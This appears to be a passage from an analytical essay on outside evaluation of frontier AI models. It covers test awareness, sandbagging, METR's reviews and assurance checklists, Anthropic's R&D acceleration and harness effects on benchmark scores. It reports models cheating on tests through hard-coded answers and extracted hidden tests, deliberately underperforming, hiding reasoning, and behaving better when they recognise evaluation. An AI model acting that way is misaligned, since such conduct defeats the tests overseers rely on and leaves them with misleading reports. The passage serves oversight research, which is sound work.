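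Ordinary outside access is not enough. The three tools that performed best count as black-box because they involve only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them. Raw text completion, for example, means sending the model text without the usual division into a user's message and an assistant's reply, so that the model continues it like any other document. A developer could allow this without revealing any activations, which makes it one of the easiest improvements to outside testing, provided the tester knows how to use it. Without the helper AI, the investigator often didn't use the tool, and the gain disappeared.

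The investigator's lack of skill probably also explains part of the white-box tools' poor results. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features about programming competitions, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator, or a person, might have caught it. Honesty steering had a different fault. The steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator wasted time on those confessions.

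Black-box methods failed badly in the sandbagging game, but that experiment tested for something different, so its results need not conflict with these. A model that flatters people will eventually flatter the tester, so the evidence is somewhere in its outputs and the problem is to provoke it. A model that imitates a weaker model leaves much less to find, because its transcript can look exactly the same as if it lacked the ability it is hiding. Black-box access therefore seems better suited to finding bad habits than to ruling out dangerous abilities. Even for habits, the results were poor on the hardest models, where the average success rate was 22.2% and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

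### Models that recognise a test

A test would also miss a bad habit that the model showed only when it thought nobody was checking. According to O'Brien, the UK institute's tests found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If that trend continues, reading the chain of thought will reveal this awareness less and less often.

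Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) bases its case on the risk that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests will behave well during an evaluation and differently afterwards. To check for this, a tester has to remove the model's belief that it is being tested, and standard black-box access offers no reliable way to do this. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards and the activations. If a developer has its own method of suppressing test awareness, Apollo wants it to give outsiders an equivalent, such as an interface for switching the suppression on without handling the weights.

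Apollo's strongest evidence comes from its work with OpenAI on o3. The researchers edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they deleted the passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a separate comparison, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who simply ran the test would have clearly seen the problem but underestimated it by almost half. The experiment required less access than Apollo's title suggests, since the researchers edited only text, not activations.

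For evidence about activations, Apollo relies on what Anthropic found in its own models. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, Anthropic detected unspoken awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5% in Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model stated. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

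Probes can be wrong, as they were on double negatives in the sandbagging game, so some of the 6.5% may be false alarms. Honesty steering made models confess to things they hadn't done, so some of the extra misbehaviour under steering could be a side effect of the steering itself. Apollo says evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. This is a sensible precaution, but the figures don't show that it's true. Apollo also evaluates models for a living and would benefit from the access it recommends.

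Its argument still counts against self-assessment in one respect. If only the developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, outsiders can't check the tests that matter most as models improve and have to take the developer's word for the results. The developer could fix this by offering them the interface.

### How far the results carry over to frontier models

Nearly all of the measurements come from behaviours that researchers planted in open models much weaker than today's best, which could distort the results in either direction. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training leaves recognisable traces in a model's activations, so white-box tools may find planted behaviours more easily than ones that emerged by themselves. The sandbagging game may have been unfair to other methods, because the red team directly trained its models to underperform. The models had no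 need to reason about underperforming, so their chain of thought contained nothing incriminating. A real sandbagger might have to reason about it, which would give testers evidence to find.

Fine-tuning might also work less well on a model that has its own reasons for hiding an ability. Such a model could perform well whenever it suspected it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues therefore regard their success with training as provisional.

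Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, though developers had sometimes let outsiders do some fine-tuning. At that point, the evidence on what activations reveal in a frontier model came from the developers themselves, and no outsider had measured how much white-box access would reduce outsiders' errors. Research on open models suggests that fine-tuning would help a lot in testing for dangerous capabilities, and that examining a model's internals would help somewhat but unreliably. Examining internals has the same limits for developers, because having the activations doesn't mean knowing how to interpret them. The blue team ignored a correct reading of Cedar because it had no way to check it.

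The rules also forbade that team to work out which original model each of the five came from, because it could then have compared each model's scores with its original's. Cedar's original did far better than Cedar on the tests where Cedar sandbagged, so the difference would have been hard to miss. A developer has the earlier versions of its own models and is free to make that comparison.

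## What training records and unreleased versions reveal

Developers keep earlier versions of a model and a record of its training, which covers the data, the behaviour they rewarded, the computing power they used and the model's scores along the way. Outsiders usually get only the finished model. The training record can change how a test score should be interpreted.

### One score, several meanings

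Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking problems, and the developer's policy calls for stronger precautions at 50. (These numbers and the variations on them below are invented.) The model looks well below that threshold to an outsider.

A model may solve 30 of 100 test problems after training on data that contained 20 of the problems and their solutions. If it solved all 20 from memory, it solved only 10 of the 80 it had never seen, or 12.5%. An outsider can guard against this by writing new problems, but the developer can search the training data. A score of 30 can also understate the danger. If the developer filtered material on hacking out of the data, an attacker with the weights might restore some of that knowledge by fine-tuning.

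The developer also knows what it rewarded. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scoring program is flawed, the model can learn to fool it. A developer that penalises the cheating it catches may end up with an honest model, or with one that cheats only in ways the developer doesn't detect, and the two can get the same test results.

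In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR raised the worry that Claude Opus 4 might have learned to hide its cheating, because Anthropic had trained the model against the reward hacks the company caught. Anthropic argued that it hadn't, because mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code, and a model learning to hide would have dropped the mentions faster. METR answered that it wasn't obvious what rates to expect from such a model.

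How the developer treated the chain of thought in training affects how to interpret any low score. Suppose the model's reasoning on the 70 problems it failed shows only sincere-looking attempts. If training put no pressure on the reasoning, that is decent evidence that the model can't solve them. If the developer penalised reasoning about deception, the transcripts are much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to leave such reasoning out.

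Figures on computing power also help testers interpret a score. *Effective compute* is an estimate of how much computation it would have taken to reach a model's performance with a fixed set of algorithms, so it counts better methods as well as more hardware. If the previous model scored 28 and the new one had ten times its effective compute, a score of 30 is suspiciously low, and the testers should look for sandbagging, weak elicitation or a broken test. If the new model had barely more, they should expect a score of about 30. METR considered Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute especially important in judging what Opus 4 could do.

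Checkpoints show how a model's scores changed during training. Scores of 10, 20 and 30 at successive checkpoints suggest that the next model could pass 50, while three scores of 30 in a row suggest a plateau. If an earlier checkpoint scored 55 and the final model scored 30, something late in training lowered the result, and someone has to find out whether the model lost the skill or stopped showing it. For Opus 4, Anthropic gave METR details on whether the final score on a software-engineering benchmark matched an extrapolation from early in reinforcement learning. METR also asked about a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early snapshots and what Anthropic had done to remove it.

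### Written assurances

A developer may not want to hand over its training record, so METR has tried asking for written answers about it instead. It first did this in August 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. METR had another AI read GPT-5's reasoning, which caught many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That judgment depends on how candid the reasoning is, so METR relied partly on an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm or deny. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

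METR used a similar checklist that autumn for its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic had argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR asked the company to say whether it could confirm each assumption, and briefly why. Among them were that:

- nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability covered by Anthropic's thresholds;
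- the model had no surprising features that METR hadn't heard about, such as a scratchpad that many copies share;
- the model didn't do large amounts of hidden computation between one visible piece of text and the next;
- nobody had trained the chain of thought to look legible or innocent, and METR was seeing it raw;
- no checkpoint had shown signs of sandbagging, under monitoring that should have caught it;
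- METR had enough access to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.

METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, which gives anyone who knows an answer is wrong a chance to object. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the answers, as a check for misrepresentation. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact volunteers and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

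A follow-up question from METR was more useful than the interview. Anthropic had initially indicated that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem in the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had the training record all along, but had drawn too reassuring a conclusion from it before METR asked.

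METR then cited the correction to challenge one of Anthropic's three main claims, that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. A model that has learned not to write about misaligned goals might pursue them without writing anything, and recognising a test may be simple enough to need no written reasoning. METR still agreed that the risk was low, and thought serious trouble unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

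In the economic models above, a written answer would fall somewhere between a bare verdict and evidence that a reviewer can verify. A false answer is riskier for the developer than a vague one, because it leaves a document that employees can contradict. But METR couldn't verify the effective-compute estimates that Anthropic shared, and it couldn't publish the checklist answers, so the public can't check them. METR warned that its practices would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

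### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A year later, METR got much more than answers to a checklist. It wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI development, since strong acceleration could suddenly produce dangerous abilities. Ordinary tests had become little help. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored near the top and further gains hardly showed.

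From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic with access to internal data and researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

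Mowshowitz quotes METR's own summary of what it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves its own successors). The material included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and how much the agents spent on them;
- historical data on how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become;
- computing power for training, by area;
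- headcount, and which staff the company credited with which progress;
- surveys in which teams estimated how much AI helped them, and counts of the code they wrote;
- Anthropic's forecasts for a future model;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's team met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it thought knew most about measuring acceleration. But Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR worked entirely from records and conversations. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it neither requested nor received a chance to run the unreleased models itself.

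METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the index rose 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is too narrow, because it only covers uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included models from every developer, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

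Most of METR's team judged, from the index and everything else they had seen, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that can be stated clearly and graded. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate could be too high for several reasons, including an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before the speed-up. It could also be too low, for instance if the index understates what the models can do in practice.

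The records also helped METR investigate what caused the acceleration. It was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious explanation. It thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. Its estimate was perhaps 80%, which it called substantially uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause, so working inside the company isn't enough to settle the question.

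METR was least sure whether anything would stop the acceleration. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would block progress within twelve months, but its understanding of these bottlenecks "changed several times as we received more detailed information", and it wasn't confident in its final view. This is strong evidence for the value of inside knowledge, because METR already had better access than nearly any outsider before it, and further detail could still change its view. A review half as long, or one based only on published figures, might well have reached a different answer without anybody noticing.

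### What the public figures suggested

Outsiders had still tried to work out whether AI research was speeding up. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) looked at revenue, among other measures. The combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But this is a poor guide to the speed of research. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company grew any faster than before.

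Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the code was as good and as concise as before. He presented this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

Public benchmark scores couldn't show whether progress had sped up. Claude Mythos scored well above the earlier trend, but as Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that this was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't changed. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year and a new model scores 8 points above the trend. If that was a single jump, models six months later should score about 5 points higher than the new model. If progress has doubled in speed, they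 should score about 10 points higher. Nobody can tell which is true until those later models exist.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Adding these models made a lasting change in the rate more plausible than a single jump.

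| Estimate of how much faster progress or research has become | Factor |
|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, expecting for 2026 | 1.15–1.3 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku system card, from its index | about 1.7 |
| METR, from the index with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, from the index with Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
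| METR, overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3 plausible) |

These figures, the first three from Mowshowitz's account, don't all measure quite the same thing, but Anthropic's published estimates were closer to METR's than the outside forecast was. Including the unreleased models moved the index estimate only from about 1.7 to 1.9, well within its margin of error. They were more useful for telling a jump from a trend than for refining the estimate. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the inside evidence apparently changed the minds of people who follow the subject professionally.

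### Twelve times the work, twice the speed

Anthropic's system cards also contained much larger numbers, from surveys of its own staff. For Claude Opus 4.5, the median heavy user reported being twice as productive with AI, according to a LessWrong post by wunan. The post also quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspects that such reports are inflated. For Mythos, the reported productivity multiple was four. In October 2026, employees who answered informal Slack polls put the effect of the best internal model at about twelvefold, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

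Many outsiders didn't believe this. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, a factor of four would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having staff who did four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. The author thought that very unlikely.

But a large gain in productivity can produce only a modest gain in speed, and Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a simple model of why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. She treats capabilities as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in method that get more out of the same computation. If training compute grows no faster than before, the multipliers must grow about 2.5 to 3 times as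 fast for the product to grow twice as fast. She widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Finding multipliers takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so AI has to multiply the work by 4 to 9 to speed progress up by 2 to 3 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to around 10. She notes that this fits well with the 12 that staff reported.

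By the same arithmetic, a true fourfold gain in labour would double the growth of the multipliers and speed up overall progress by 1.5 to 1.7 times, at least at first. That is about what Anthropic claimed in its system cards. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the model is crude and METR treated the Slack polls, in which staff voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. But the example shows that an outsider can learn little from a productivity figure without knowing how the company's experiments, computing power and staff fit together.

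### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

While METR was starting its work, Anthropic published its own assessment in an August risk report, which rated the danger from automated research as low. Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors the same day.

METR read the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration factor in that version was just below two. The company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

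The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate. It resembles the reports in Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the expert gives an interval but not the exact number. A reader who hears "less than two" may think of 1.3, and nobody outside the company could have known that its own estimate was almost two.

The factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take more precautions. As Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities advance, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

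METR used the same access for its review of the August report, which came out alongside the assessment. In May it had found that the previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. This time it accepted the low rating for the models of 15 July, but still thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

Cotra goes further and thinks, based on the public documents, that Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. This reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR's factor of two is relative to Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained pace before AI mattered. If Anthropic was unusually slow during METR's baseline period, which METR mentions as a possibility, the factor would be smaller under the policy's definition.

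With access to much of Anthropic's information, METR confirmed the company's main conclusion but disputed where the company stood on a threshold. This makes it hard to argue that outsiders couldn't use such information. METR needed a lot of help from Anthropic's staff to interpret it, but still reached a less comfortable conclusion than Anthropic had published.

### Taking METR's word for it

Everyone else has to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also largely missing. METR kept the right to disclose that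 Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

Earlier METR reviews had far less redacted, and the reviewers who saw the most could publish the smallest share of what they saw. Anthropic's redactions in the 2025 sabotage report were relatively small, and METR found them reasonable. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents run unauthorised inside four companies, METR stated that no redacted information mattered to its conclusions except where noted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had no redactions in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

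Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where it stands against its scaling policy.

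McCandlish's roadmap argument is a fairly good reason for not publishing the evidence. It is a weaker reason for showing it to only one outside organisation. METR's team was small, and it had conflicts to manage: one member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. (The METR team that now has employee-like access works under different terms.)

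METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. This ambiguity makes a trusted verdict more important, and METR concludes that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

Cotra (2026) had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Strangers can rely on an accountant's signature because accountants share rules about what it certifies. Nobody has such rules for deciding whether a company's research has doubled in speed, so a second team with the same files might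 in good faith estimate a speedup of only 1.4 times.

One way to find out would be to have a second team read the files. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report. That would let more people read the evidence without necessarily giving competitors the roadmap.

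## Skill at getting a model to show what it can do

Training records help people interpret a score, but the score is meaningful only if the test was run well. In 2024 Meta published a set of hacking tests, CyberSecEval 2, and reported a 5% success rate at exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Project Zero, Google's security research team, then reached 100% by making simple changes to the harness. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites this as one of several tests that badly underestimated AI models. Other researchers had reported success rates of up to 40% for GPT-4o on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles. Petrov and Volkov's team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks of work.

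*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines several useful terms. A model *exhibits* an ability if it does the task well across a representative range of inputs. It *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task. (A prompt that includes a French dictionary doesn't prove that the model knows French.) If such a prompt exists but a tester doesn't know it, the ability is hidden from that tester. The same ability can therefore be hidden from an outside evaluator but obvious to the developer. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the score a tester gets and the score the best methods would get.

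This gap changes the earlier comparison between a biased developer and a less informed outsider. That comparison assumed that the outsider's errors cancel out, but a test that fails to bring out an ability underestimates it. The outsider with good access typically missed by 0.15, which gave the regulator an expected loss of 0.0225. If weak elicitation also makes the outsider's verdicts 0.15 too low on average, the loss doubles to 0.045, slightly more than the 0.04 from following the developer. This advantage depends on the developer being the better tester, because a developer that elicits badly adds its own shortfall to its bias.

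### Which skills belong to the maker

Suppose again that a model stalls at machine four of the simulated company network. Several possible remedies need little inside knowledge. The tester can rewrite the prompt and see whether the model does better. One entrant in a hacking contest that Petrov and Volkov organised spent 17 hours designing an agent, and many of the prompt changes were meant to stop the model from guessing the answer or to make it inspect the problem before choosing a plan. Others recommended tools that this model handled well, which the entrant had learned by trial and error. Security specialists know what tools a break-in requires, probably better than most AI company staff. Allowing more attempts, or a larger budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), mainly takes money.

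The maker's private knowledge matters more for the harness, meaning the memory, tools and message formats a model works with. A model is trained with a particular harness and may do worse in a different one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a set of programming tasks with a standard outside harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites scores on a similar benchmark of 33% with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

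The choice of harness doesn't always matter this much. When METR (2026) moved its tests of long software tasks to new evaluation software in January, this explained only a small share of the changes in its results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far rankings of models agree when only the harness changes, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It found agreement of 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on another, with wide margins of error. Some reported gaps are partly noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there were only 15 tasks, and the noise from running each task once was about half the size of that change.

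*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* summarises a comparison of 33 harnesses in which the models' ranking stayed stable from one harness to another but their scores became harder to predict. A capability threshold concerns what one model can do, so the absolute score matters more for safety than the ranking. Harnesses are therefore a bigger problem for dangerous-capability tests than for leaderboards.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

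One of the largest harness effects so far appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. The benchmark scores models partly on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs it, is a different organisation from the ARC whose evaluation team became METR.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what its staff found when they examined some of Sol's attempts. The test harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the rules of the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains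 its models to keep their earlier reasoning, and it summarises conversations that grow too long instead of cutting off the beginning, which it calls compaction. With both features switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its standard harness lets the model write notes and carry them from one move to the next. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores, on games that it hasn't made public:

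| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's context management | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The model and the games were the same, so the extra points came from what Astra could remember. The best results in the two columns are 37 points apart, but at equal reasoning effort the gap runs from 36 points to about 80. Extra reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness but hardly at all in OpenAI's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the standard one by 34 points. At equal effort, the standard harness also cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much to run.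 A tester can't necessarily make up for a poor harness with a bigger budget.

If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous ability, the higher figure would be the relevant one, because an attacker could switch on the same features. An evaluator who reported 62.7% as Astra's limit would have badly underestimated the model.

But the gap doesn't measure how much OpenAI knows that outsiders can't find out. ARC Prize, an outsider, ran the test that produced 99.9%. Any customer can use both features through OpenAI's programming interface, and OpenAI had publicly advised testers to do so in July. ARC Prize chose a plain harness for its standard score to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, rather than to find the most that Astra could do.

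The gap also doesn't show how far Astra improved on its predecessor. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, said the model "saturates" the benchmark with 99.9%. Many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. (TNW admits that its own coverage did the same.) The comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%.

OpenAI's real advantage was noticing that something was wrong. It expected a better score from Sol and knew how it had trained the model, so it looked for a fault in the test. It says this wasn't the first time it had traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning. Outsiders apparently keep making this mistake even though the features are publicly documented, so documentation alone isn't enough. But OpenAI also had a good reason to investigate, because a low score on a famous benchmark is bad publicity. A company has much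 less reason to look for faults in a test of bioweapons knowledge when its model scores low.

### When the result depends on a ruling

An evaluator with good access and a good harness must still decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up Codex, its coding harness.

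METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested on its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol included exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

When a model cheats, METR usually counts the attempt as a failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the informative long tasks, and the estimate becomes 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes raises the estimate past 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3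 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

Treating a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, and treating it as a success assumes that finding the loophole is as good as doing the work. The transcripts can't show which is closer to the truth, and OpenAI's staff would have to make the same choice. (For a test of hacking ability, one might reasonably count a clever exploit of the test as evidence of the skill itself.)

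Further testing might help, since METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. Changing the harness may not help, though. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, moved GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their makers' harnesses to a shared one. GPT-5.4's cheating rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Sonnet's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but neither change was statistically significant. Cheating was also hard to identify on some tasks. For one group of them, one AI judge put the rate at 11.7% and another put it at 21.0%.

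METR decided that none of its three numbers was a robust measurement, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. From these it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. METR's verdict therefore depended partly on the developer's own results.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

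Fine-tuning is the part of elicitation where a developer's resources ought to help most, and OpenAI used them to study its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good training infrastructure and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as that attacker, using the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

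They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without damaging its other abilities. For biology, they trained it further with a web browser and a collection of specialist questions. For hacking, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds a hidden string by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw.

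The biology scores rose substantially, mostly from removing refusals and adding the browser. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on nearly every internal biology test, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. Training made little difference in hacking. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no model solved any of the simulated networks without hints. The model made no attempt to use the browser 74% of the time.

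The researchers also tried training gpt-oss on another model's successful solutions, having it choose the best of several possible next steps, and giving it repeated attempts. None of these added more than four percentage points or would have brought the model up to o3's level. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching public code for flaws may be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would probably be noticed long before then.

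On this evidence, OpenAI's advantage over outside testers was smaller than you might expect from its resources. Outsiders routinely strip refusals from open models, and they can also give a model a browser. They mostly lack the advanced training methods, but those added little to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues warn that they may have missed some ability because their training data was limited and their harness was basic, and other researchers had got better results from harnesses that delegate parts of a task to several agents. So even a developer with the weights and a large budget may not have found everything the model could do.

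### What the reviewers changed

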